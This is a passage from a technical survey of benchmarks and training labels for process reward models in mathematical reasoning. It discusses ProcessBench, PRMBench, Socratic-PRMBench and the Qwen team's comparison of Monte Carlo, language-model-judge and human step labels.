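Results from Zhang and colleagues at Qwen show how the formula works. On MATH, their Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was right on 68.0% of faulty solutions and 90.4% of correct ones, which gives an F1 of 77.6, close to the ordinary average of 79.2. A model they trained on Math-Shepherd's data was right on 4.0% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions and 95.0% of correct ones, which gives an F1 of only 7.7, compared with an ordinary average of 49.5. The F1 is so low because that model marks almost every solution as correct, and a model that did so for every solution would get an F1 of 0.

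A PRM scores each step, so evaluators need a rule for turning the scores into one verdict. They take the first step that the PRM classes as wrong, or −1 if there is none. The flamingo solution from earlier has scores of 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94, with steps numbered from 0. If steps scoring below a threshold of 0.5 are classed as wrong, the verdict correctly identifies step 1 as the first error. With a threshold of 0.2, the verdict would be −1.

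Zheng and colleagues took the verdicts of Math-Shepherd, the RLHFlow models and their own PRM directly from the models' good-or-bad predictions. For Skywork's two models, which give a numerical score, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the GSM8K set and used it for all four sets. This favours the Skywork models on GSM8K, where the threshold was tuned on the test cases themselves, but may hurt them on harder problems, where a different threshold might work better.

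The paper measures this effect by using the best threshold for each set. Skywork's 7B model then rises from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH, from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. Its overall score rises from 42.1 to 43.9, and the 1.5B model's rises from 36.4 to 38.6. The fitted threshold therefore lowers the Skywork models' overall scores by about two points, far too little to explain their poor results on the olympiad sets.

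The change on OlympiadBench comes almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The 7B model's accuracy rises from 31.9% to 48.1% on correct solutions and from 17.9% to 18.9% on faulty ones. Fewer false alarms can raise both figures, because a PRM that flags a correct step before the first error gets the error's location wrong, even if it would also have flagged the error itself. Longer solutions give a PRM more chances to raise a false alarm. If its mistakes were independent, a PRM that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps would approve 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 63% of correct nine-step ones.

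Some later evaluators use a fixed threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, counts a step as wrong if its score is below 0.5, which avoids tuning on the test set.

Zheng and colleagues gave the same test to general language models, which they used as critic models. They prompted each model to go through the solution paragraph by paragraph and end with the number of the first wrong one. For the cosine problem, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Qwen, worked through several identities before it substituted θ = 30° into the one the solution claimed. It found that cos 150° is −√3/2, the negative of cos 30°, and answered paragraph 2.

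A critic can also pick the right step for a bad reason. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that found the labelled step in a problem about handshakes but then gave 22 as the corrected answer instead of 12. In that paper, a critique therefore counted as successful only if it also led to a correct solution. The standard ProcessBench score has no such condition, and most PRMs could not be tested on one because they return numbers without explanations.

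### The first results

The table gives the main F1 scores from December 2024. GPT-4o was then OpenAI's general-purpose model and o1-mini its smaller reasoning model.

| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, Deepseek-Data | PRM | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral-Data | PRM | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
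| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork, 1.5B | PRM | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Critic | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critic | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
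| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

None of the PRMs that other groups had released scored 25 or higher on either olympiad set. They missed most of the errors there, and several also rejected many correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, RLHFlow's Mistral-Data model found 8.2% of the errors and approved 43.1% of the correct solutions. The two EurusPRM models, released around the end of the month, did no better, averaging 31.2 and 31.3 in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

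Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that existing PRMs do worse than critic models holds only for the larger critics. Both Skywork models beat every critic with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best of which was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A PRM also scores all the steps in one pass, whereas a critic has to write out its reasoning.

The open critics had another advantage, because each of their results is a majority vote over eight critiques. Voting raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average by less than three points over a single greedy critique, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. It raised QwQ-32B-Preview's average by 22 points. With a single greedy critique, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 49.1, well below the 61.9 that GPT-4o reached with one critique. The paper's conclusion that QwQ-32B-Preview was competitive with GPT-4o therefore depends on giving it eight attempts. The highest score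 in the table belongs to o1-mini, which had one attempt.

The most useful comparison for PRM developers is with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which the team trained as a baseline. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K's human labels, counting a step as correct if it was true but made no progress. Removing problems that overlapped with the test data left about 265,000 training samples. Qwen describes the model on its download page as a baseline for reproducing the benchmark results.

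This simple fine-tuned model beat Skywork's 7B model by 14 points on average and by more than 20 on each olympiad set. Without the fine-tuning, the base model scored only 19.9 as a critic. The fine-tuned model's training data included no labels for olympiad problems like those in the two hardest sets. It missed more than 60% of the errors in those sets but marked over 86% of the correct solutions as correct.

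Zheng and colleagues blame the weakness of the other PRMs on Monte Carlo labels. The labels depend on the model that finishes the solutions, so a PRM trained on them may not judge steps from other models well. The model finishing a solution can also reach the right answer after a wrong step, as in the duck-egg example, and this should happen more often on hard problems.

The results fit this explanation. The PRM800K model dropped less sharply than the others, although it too had trained on nothing harder than MATH, which suggests that unfamiliar problems were not the only difficulty. *SCAN* (2025), a later paper on cleaning up Monte Carlo labels, describes two kinds of mistake in them. Some labels mark a solution as fully correct although it contains an error, and others put the error at the wrong step. A PRM trained on such labels would tend to do badly on ProcessBench, which tests whether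 a model can find the first error in a solution or recognize that there is none.

But the December results cannot confirm the explanation. Skywork's undisclosed labels may not come from Monte Carlo estimation. The models also differ in their base model, training problems and amount of data. PRM800K has a further advantage because many of its labellers stopped at the first error, so its labels closely match the ProcessBench task. A proper test would be to train the same model on different labels for the same solutions, as the Qwen team did in its next paper.

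Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) chose not to use ProcessBench in *Reasoning Jury*, their work at Amazon. They argue that modern models have nearly solved its two easier sets of problems, and that all four sets have been public long enough for models to have seen the problems and solutions in training. A model could then find an error by remembering the right solution instead of checking the steps. ProcessBench's solutions are also short by current standards, averaging 264 tokens for GSM8K and about 760 for the olympiad sets, compared with about 2,000 in *Hard2Verify*.

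### Right answers with faulty steps

The annotations also show how often a solution reaches the right answer even though one of its steps is wrong:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the right answer | 200 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, with a faulty step | 7 | 94 | 161 | 259 |
| Share | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Uesato and colleagues had already measured how often GSM8K solutions with correct answers contain errors, and the share was small for their better models too. Zheng and colleagues present their results as the first evidence that this share rises with problem difficulty. It was higher on harder problems for every model that wrote solutions, and no model stood out as especially prone to such errors. When Zhang and colleagues had people check correct-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, they found the same rise from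 GSM8K to Omni-MATH.

The exact figures are less certain, particularly for Omni-MATH. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of its faulty solutions, and the discarded solutions could change the result in either direction. If the team discarded 30% of the right-answer solutions in this set, the same as its overall rate, it would have started with about 714. The share with a faulty step would then be 36% if none of the discarded solutions had one, and 66% if all of them did. The true share may be closer to 66%, because annotators who all see a mistake but place it at different steps count as disagreeing. Even 36% is far above the 3.5% for GSM8K.

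The share also depends on what counts as an error. ProcessBench annotators could mark a step as wrong because it lacked a necessary justification, and olympiad solutions contain many steps that need one. For example, a model might guess a pattern from small cases, state it without proof and get the right number. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false just because its justification was incomplete. They studied physics solutions by the much newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a false step in 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers (16%).

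Other studies use different measures. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), human graders compared solutions with a reference list of reasoning steps. Of 996 solutions with the right answer, 66 (6.6%) got 3 points or fewer for their reasoning, which suggests much more serious problems than one faulty step. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives examples of models reaching correct answers in olympiad mathematics through flawed arguments. The problem has therefore outlasted the 2024 models, but no single rate applies across models and subjects.

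Zheng and colleagues infer from their figures that rewarding models only for final answers has a basic limitation. On the Omni-MATH set, a script that compares answers would have rewarded 259 solutions with a faulty step and 241 without one. This reward would still favour correct reasoning to some extent, because the 500 solutions with wrong answers all contain an error and would get nothing. But it could not teach a model to prefer the 241 sound solutions to the 259 faulty ones. The paper includes no training runs that test whether this makes a model's reasoning worse, or whether a PRM's step scores would help.

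## PRMBench and the detection of planted errors

ProcessBench shows where a solution first goes wrong but not what kind of mistake it is, and its errors are those that twelve models happened to make. A month later, in *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) started with correct solutions and had GPT-4o plant a chosen kind of error in each one. This let them score models separately on nine classes of test case. They also labelled every step, including those after the first error.

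### How the errors got into the solutions

The correct solutions came from PRM800K. GPT-4o received a problem, its answer, a correct solution and a description of one type of error, and had to produce a solution that "appears plausible but is incorrect". It could change steps, add new ones or alter the problem. It returned the new solution with a list of the faulty steps and an explanation. The step labels therefore originally come from GPT-4o, whereas mathematicians supplied the labels in ProcessBench.

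A program removed outputs that did not follow the required format. Five volunteers then checked 10% of the cases, or about 620. They judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, and over 98% of the new solutions different from the originals. If that sample is typical, up to 500 cases in the whole benchmark could have an unsuitable change.

PRMBench has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. The average case has 13.4 steps, nearly twice as many as in ProcessBench. About two of its steps are faulty, and the first faulty step is around step 8.

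### The nine classes

The classes fall into three groups, called simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. The examples below come from the paper.

| Group | Class | What the solution contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundancy | A step that adds nothing | Dividing 1.50 by 1,200, then doing the same division again |
| Simplicity | Circular logic | An argument that returns to its starting point | Assuming that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2 in order to confirm it |
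| Soundness | Factual error | A claim that contradicts known facts or the problem | Adding a 10% fee that the problem does not mention |
| Soundness | Contradiction between steps | A step that conflicts with another step | Using x² = x − 1 after deriving x² = x + 1 |
| Soundness | Theory from the wrong domain | A rule that does not apply here | Replacing x³ with the cube root of x |
| Soundness | Overconfident error | A false claim made with unwarranted certainty | "Correcting" a right answer of 1,250 to 12,500 |
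| Sensitivity | Missing precondition | An argument that ignores a necessary condition | Accepting x = −2 in an equation that contains √(x − 3) |
| Sensitivity | Disguised error | A false claim that closely resembles a true one | Extending a theorem about single functions to vectors |
| Sensitivity | Several valid solutions | No error, only another correct solution | Finding the price of a pencil by a different route |

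The disguised error concerns the mean value theorem. For a smooth function of one variable, the theorem guarantees a point in an interval where the slope equals the average slope over that interval. If the function's value is a vector with three components, each component has such a point, but the three points may differ. The problem asks for a proof that one point works for all three. The original solution refutes this with a counterexample, while GPT-4o's version gives a false proof that relies on the theorem extending to vectors.

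PRMBench's error classes overlap. Song and colleagues define both overconfident errors and the use of theories from the wrong domain as special kinds of factual error, so a low score in one class does not identify a distinct weakness.

The first eight classes have 750 to 758 cases each. The last has only 165, which the team made by having QwQ-32B-Preview solve the problems and keeping the correct solutions.

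### A formula for the wrong operation

One of the paper's cases shows how difficult it can be to label every step. The problem asks for the product of four terms, 1 + cos(π/8), 1 + cos(3π/8), 1 + cos(5π/8) and 1 + cos(7π/8). The first seven steps correctly reduce it to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. The solution then uses a formula for adding sines, although it needs to multiply them:

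| Step | Content | Label | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Proposes the formula for a sum of sines | Wrong | The formula exists but does not help |
| 9 | States the formula | Wrong | Yes |
| 10 | Applies it to sin(π/8) + sin(3π/8) | Wrong | Yes |
| 11 | Simplifies this to 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8) | Wrong | Yes |
| 12 | Evaluates it as 2 · 1 · √2/2 | Wrong | No |
| 13 | Gets √2 | Wrong | No |
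| 14 | Notes that this does not help with the product | Wrong | Yes |
| 15 | Concludes that the product is 1/8 | Wrong | Yes, but without justification |
| 16 | Says the mistake did not change the answer | Correct | Yes |

The paper's explanation lists steps 8 to 13 as wrong, but its labels also include steps 14 and 15. The reported results are based on the labels, since GPT-4o's accuracy of 93.8%, or 15 of 16 steps, is only possible with them.

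The solution takes a useless route at step 8, but its first false statement is in step 12. A PRM that approved steps 9 to 11 would lose marks for accepting true statements. Google's Gemini-2.0-thinking, an early reasoning model, defensibly approved steps 9, 11 and 14, but it also wrongly approved steps 12 and 13. Math-Shepherd flagged only the last two steps.

The prompt the team used to generate redundant steps contains a similar problem. One of its worked examples lists steps 4, 7 and 8 as faulty, but the explanation mentions only 4 and 7. Step 8 reads "That's the final answer", which also appears in the correct original. These two examples suggest that even a perfect checker would score below 100, though they are too few to show how common such labels are. Song and colleagues report a score of 83.8 for humans.

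### PRMScore

The main measure, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores, one for faulty steps and one for correct steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For faulty steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty steps that the model flags.

PRMScore = w₁ × F1 on faulty steps + w₂ × F1 on correct steps

Song and colleagues say they chose the weights to separate models as clearly as possible. Their results match weights of one half each. Gemini-2.0-thinking, for example, has F1 scores of 47.8 and 89.7, which average to 68.8. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that adopts the measure, states these weights explicitly.

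PRMScore gives equal weight to the F1 scores for correct and faulty steps, which matters because about 84% of the steps are correct. A model that approved every step would get an F1 of about 91 on correct steps and 0 on faulty ones, so its PRMScore would be about 46. ProcessBench's harmonic mean would give the same model 0. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also notes this difference between the two averages. It uses both benchmarks but leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison.

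The PRMBench paper gives 50 as the score for random guessing and concludes that the best models are only slightly better. But a model that flipped a coin for each step would score about 43. A random guesser would have to approve about 84% of steps, the true share of correct steps, to reach 50. The gap between 50 and the top model score of 68.8 is also hard to interpret without the human score. The best models are a little over halfway from 50 to human performance.

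### Results and the bias towards approval

The table shows how often each model approved correct steps and flagged faulty ones. DeepSeek-R1 is an open reasoning model, and MetaMath-7B is a language model fine-tuned for mathematics. The team tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 cases to save money.

| Model | Type | Correct steps approved (%) | Faulty steps flagged (%) | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
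| Gemini-2.0-thinking | Critic | 89.0 | 49.8 | 68.8 |
| o1-mini (394 cases) | Critic | 86.9 | 55.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 93.8 | 38.7 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (394 cases) | Critic | 83.1 | 60.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 82.9 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 95.4 | 30.6 | 65.5 |
| Skywork, 7B | PRM | 88.5 | 42.7 | 65.1 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral-Data | PRM | 90.2 | 17.9 | 54.4 |
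| RLHFlow, Deepseek-Data | PRM | 95.0 | 13.0 | 54.2 |
| MetaMath-7B | Critic | 90.9 | 9.1 | 49.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 51.5 | 61.1 | 47.0 |

The first five models are too close to rank. With two worked examples in the prompt, Gemini-2.0-thinking scored 68.8 and GPT-4o scored 66.8. Removing the examples reversed their order, with GPT-4o at 68.1 and Gemini-2.0-thinking at 67.8.

Most PRMs are biased towards approving steps. RLHFlow's Deepseek-Data model approved 95.0% of correct steps but flagged only 13.0% of faulty ones. The critics have the same bias, but it is weaker. A specialised medical PRM in *MedPRMBench* had the opposite bias. It caught 83.8% of faulty steps but raised so many false alarms that it scored 56.1, compared with 75.4 for GPT-5.4 as a critic.

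Math-Shepherd came last partly because of how PRMScore is calculated. MetaMath-7B approved 90.9% of correct steps and 90.9% of faulty ones, so its approvals did not distinguish between them. It still scored almost three points more than Math-Shepherd, which approved 51.5% of correct steps and 38.9% of faulty ones. PRMScore favors models that approve about as many steps as are correct. The number a model approves depends on the threshold for calling a step wrong, so Math-Shepherd might have scored higher with a more lenient threshold.

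Two of the PRMs, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, also caught errors more often when they came later in the solution. GPT-4o and Gemini did about equally well wherever the errors were. Song and colleagues suspect a bias in the PRMs, and the sine example fits this. Math-Shepherd's scores there fall from 87.5 out of 100 at the first step to 43.5 at the last, although the last step counts as correct. A model whose scores fall as the solution goes on will flag more late errors even if it is no better at recognising them.

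### Redundancy and the class without errors

The redundancy class tests whether a PRM flags unnecessary steps, which most PRMs never learned to do. A PRM that learned to count true but unhelpful steps as correct, like Qwen's PRM800K baseline, should approve a repeated calculation. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 5.4% of the redundant steps, and RLHFlow's Deepseek-Data model flagged 1.2%. ReasonEval-7B, which scores validity and redundancy separately, flagged 25.1%.

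The critics had an advantage here because their prompt called for a redundancy score, but the task was still hard. GPT-4o flagged 70.4% of the redundant steps and also rejected a third of the steps that weren't redundant.

The class of several valid solutions contains no faulty steps, so a model that approves everything gets full marks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 99.7. The class has only 165 cases and little effect on the overall score, but it makes up a third of the average for the sensitivity group. Song and colleagues describe ReasonEval-34B's sensitivity average of 73.1 as a relative strength. Without this class, that average is 61.0, slightly below the model's 63.0 for soundness.

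These two classes also affect the paper's comparison of PRMs with general models. Without them, the plain average over the other seven classes is 69.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, 68.7 for DeepSeek-R1, 68.4 for o1-mini, 68.1 for Gemini-2.0-thinking and 67.7 for GPT-4o. The differences are small, but they do not support the conclusion that even the best PRMs were worse than leading general models at finding errors.

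The class scores matter because they can change more than the overall PRMScore, and in opposite directions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that retraining Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 12,000 paired examples in several rounds raised its PRMScore from 65.5 to 67.3. Its score rose by 8.2 points on circular logic and 4.2 on missing preconditions, but fell by 3.5 on overconfident errors.

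### Two scores for one Skywork model

The paper gives two scores for Skywork's 7B model, 65.1 and 36.2. The lower score comes from the first set of results, in which the model approved only 30.1% of correct steps and flagged 79.7% of faulty ones. In the revised results, which give the higher score, it approved 88.5% of correct steps and flagged 42.7% of faulty ones. The revised paper still shows 36.2 in its analysis of bias and the old Skywork results in its tables for four of the classes.

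The higher score is more plausible. The model scored 65.2 on a separate set of physics problems, and it did better than any other PRM in the paper at choosing among eight solutions, which would be surprising if it rejected 70% of correct steps. An unsuitable threshold could have produced the old result. It is therefore worth checking which set of results a PRMBench figure for the Skywork models comes from before citing it.

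The physics problems belong to PRMBench-STEM, the benchmark's extension to science. It has the same classes as PRMBench, except the one for problems with several valid solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored highest on physics with 71.1, followed by its 7B version with 66.9. Five open general models also served as critics, and the best of them, a 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 53.3. The Qwen PRMs had been trained on mathematics, so at least some of what they learned about checking steps carried over to physics.

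### Socratic-PRMBench

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by what the solver was doing when the mistake occurred. In its opening example, a solver's plan for a differential equation leaves out the step of using a given point to find the constant C. The PRM misses this flaw but flags a deduction that results from it three steps later.

The benchmark has 2,995 cases with 20 types of error across six kinds of step. To build it, the team first had GPT-4o rewrite 19,000 solutions with each step tagged by kind. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on these, then used it to solve problems from the benchmarks GSM8K, Omni-MATH, OlympiadBench and MathBench. They kept the solutions that had the right answer and in which GPT-4o found no faulty step, then had GPT-4o plant errors in them.

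Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later Google model, then checked that each planted error was plausible and of the intended type, and accepted 92.7% of the cases. Three volunteers judged a 10% sample by the same criteria, and their judgments matched Gemini's 93.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the filter worked as intended, but the criteria did not cover whether every step label was right.

Li and colleagues also use PRMScore with equal weights. Their overall results were:

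| Model | Type | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Critic | 75.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Critic | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 68.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 64.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | PRM | 61.9 |
| RLHFlow, Deepseek-Data | PRM | 51.5 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral-Data | PRM | 48.8 |
| Skywork, 7B | PRM | 43.6 |

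Every critic beat every PRM, but the team did not test Qwen's 72B PRM. The Skywork result is doubtful. According to Li and colleagues, Skywork's model approved only 22.7% of correct steps and flagged 93.0% of faulty ones, much like the old PRMBench result. They used PRMBench's evaluation software, so the same fault may have affected both results.

Math-Shepherd did much better on this benchmark than on PRMBench, approving 73.3% of correct steps instead of 51.5%, even though both benchmarks use the same measure and the same method of planting errors.

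The next table compares the six kinds of step. The scores are plain averages over the error types of each kind.

| Kind of step | What the solver does | Average first faulty step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Restates the problem | 1.5 | 60 | 65 |
| Decomposition | Splits it into smaller problems | 3.0 | 57 | 65 |
| Regathering | Collects relevant facts and principles | 3.1 | 59 | 67 |
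| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from premises | 5.4 | 71 | 79 |
| Verification | Checks earlier steps | 6.9 | 66 | 75 |
| Integration | Combines results into a conclusion | 7.2 | 79 | 81 |

Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the first three rows to training data, which they think contains too many deductions and too few steps of other kinds. But scores are also higher when the first error comes later, except for a dip at verification. An early error can make more of the following steps wrong. In solutions of the same length, transformation cases average 4.2 faulty steps and integration cases 2.0. A PRM trained only on labels up to the first error has had no training in judging the steps after it.

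The measure adds to the gap. A model that approved every step would score about 34 on transformation and 43 on integration, because the transformation cases contain more faulty steps. To separate the effect of the kind of step from that of its position, the team would need cases with different kinds of error at the same point.

### Planted and natural errors

Planting errors lets researchers create as many examples of each type of error as they want, including types that models rarely produce. But a PRM in use has to catch the mistakes models make on their own, which may look different from planted ones.

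Some planted errors are easy to recognise as artificial. PRMBench's example of a contradiction between steps begins with "Incorrectly substitute", which a model making a real mistake would not write. The sine solution ends by mentioning "the mistake". In the example of an overconfident error, the solver reaches the right answer, calls it final and then changes it without a reason. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 60.5% of the faulty steps with overconfident errors, a higher share than in any other class, perhaps partly because of such clues.

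Overall, however, this PRM flagged only 30.6% of the faulty steps in PRMBench, which plants errors in solutions to MATH problems. On the natural errors that Zheng and colleagues collected for MATH, it found the exact step 68.0% of the time. These figures cannot show which kind of error is harder to find, because PRMBench also counts redundant steps and steps that follow from an earlier mistake.

GPT-4o's results as a critic are hard to interpret because it also planted the errors in both benchmarks. It might detect its own kind of mistake more easily, or it might accept the same false steps as plausible. Both benchmarks also depend on the kinds of error that one model could generate on request.

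No study appears to have tested the same PRMs on planted and natural errors in otherwise similar solutions. *ToolPRMBench*, a later benchmark for agents that use software tools, includes isolated single-step errors and failures from complete runs. Each case pairs a correct action with a plausible wrong one, so a PRM has to pick the correct action rather than judge whether a single step is acceptable.

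## What the Qwen team learned about training labels

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen published a comparison of training labels that used the same solutions throughout and changed only the labelling method. They ran it because their first attempt at a large PRM had failed.

That attempt scaled up Math-Shepherd's method. The team collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and generated six to eight solutions to each, using the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2-Math-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. A Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct model the same size as the one that wrote the solution then generated eight completions from every step. The team trained one 7B model on hard labels and another on soft labels. For both, it dropped every step after the first one with no successful completion, so that steps built on an error would not interfere with training.

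The comparison model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the baseline from the ProcessBench paper. It used the same base model and was trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, hard | 77.0 | 45.8 | 17.9 | 20.2 | 40.2 |
| Monte Carlo, soft | 77.1 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 40.2 |
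| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The Monte Carlo models did better on GSM8K, but their scores fell sharply on the olympiad sets. The model with hard labels marked only 28.0% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions as correct and located 13.2% of the errors. Neither Monte Carlo model beat majority voting in Best-of-8.

### Predicting success and judging correctness

Zhang and colleagues concluded that their labels had trained the model for the wrong task. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, regardless of what follows. A value model predicts the chance of reaching the right answer, and that chance depends on which model finishes the solution. Counting successful completions estimates this chance, so a model trained on the counts becomes a value model.

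Labels based on completions can misjudge whether a step is correct, as a calculation with invented success rates shows. Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer still reaches the right answer 20% of the time. At least one of eight completions then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so the hard label will usually mark the step as correct. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time. All eight completions fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, in which case the hard label marks the step as wrong. Soft labels also score these steps in the wrong order, giving the wrong step 0.2 on average and the correct one 0.1.

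Raising the number of completions to 64 per step would cut the chance of rejecting the correct step to about 0.1%, but the wrong step would almost certainly pass.

The Qwen team inferred that the labels were noisy from how badly the models trained on them did. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the noise directly by comparing hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. With seven Qwen models as completers, the two agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, far below the 86% from Wang and colleagues' own check of Math-Shepherd's labels. A stronger completer did not improve agreement. Labels from a general 32B model matched the human labels on 63.1% of steps, compared with 66.5% for labels from a 1.5B mathematics model.

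*SCAN* compares the human labels on the ProcessBench solutions with labels that four models produced by Monte Carlo estimation. The models placed the first error too early mainly on problems that they seldom solved. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct placed it too late mainly on problems that it usually solved, because it could still repair the solution after the mistake. A strong completer therefore places the first error too early less often and too late more often.

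### The same solutions with different labels

For the main comparison, the Qwen team labelled 860,000 solutions by Qwen2-Math-Instruct models in two ways. One set of labels used completions from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models. For the other, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the solutions, given each problem but no reference answer. Its instructions were to check each paragraph in turn, recalculate where necessary, and stop at the first error. The team also trained models on Math-Shepherd's data and on PRM800K.

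| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

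Only the two middle rows isolate the effect of the labels. The model trained on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher on average, but the size and direction of the difference varied between problem sets. On GSM8K, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 13 points higher because it found 62.3% of the errors, compared with 44.0% for the judge-trained model. On OlympiadBench, the judge-trained model scored 20 points higher. It approved 97.1% of the correct solutions, compared with 41.3% for the Monte Carlo model, and found about twice as many errors.

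This roughly matches the noise calculation. On easy problems, a completer rarely fails all eight attempts from a correct step, so a step with no successes is probably wrong. On olympiad problems, it often fails even from correct steps, and a PRM trained on the resulting labels learns to reject correct steps.

The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite bias, approving 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but finding only 7.4% of the errors. Monte Carlo labels can therefore make a PRM too strict or too lenient, depending on the problems and the completer. Zhang and colleagues read the gap between the two Monte Carlo rows as a sign that more data still helps, but the rows also differ in which models wrote and completed the solutions.

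The human labels gave the best result from the smallest dataset, although they cover only MATH problems.

### Keeping the solutions on which two labellers agree

The team then combined its two sets of labels through consensus filtering. A solution stayed in the training data only if Monte Carlo estimation and the judge put the first error at the same step or both found no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed.

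Agreement is informative because the two methods use different evidence. Monte Carlo estimation uses the answer key but never examines the step, while the judge examines the step without knowing the answer. Suppose each method labels 60% of nine-step solutions correctly, their mistakes are independent, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the nine wrong ones. They would then agree on about 38% of solutions, and 95% of the shared labels would be right. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since both methods make more of them on hard problems. The filter probably also removes more hard problems than easy ones.

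The PRM trained on the filtered data scored much higher on ProcessBench than the one trained on the Monte Carlo labels, and about the same as the one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Zhang and colleagues describe this as better data efficiency. Filtering reduced the amount of training data but not the amount of labeling, because both methods first had to label all 860,000 solutions. At this scale, a developer could have got a similar PRM by using the judge alone, without generating the completions.

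### Hard labels, soft labels and the threshold

The team next labelled 3 million solutions, using eight completions per step, and filtered them down to 1.5 million. Before filtering, hard and soft labels gave similar results, as they had in the first attempt. After filtering, hard labels were clearly better on both ProcessBench and Best-of-8.

Zhang and colleagues identify two problems with soft labels. A correct step should get a 1, but its soft label is lower whenever some completions fail later, which makes correct steps harder to tell from wrong ones. Eight completions also give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the standard deviation of the soft label is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18.

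The filter also favours hard labels. Once the judge has confirmed that every step before the error is sound, rounding those steps' labels up to 1 is usually right, whereas soft labels stay below 1 wherever the completer struggled. This may explain why Luo and colleagues, who did not use such a filter, found that soft labels classified steps better.

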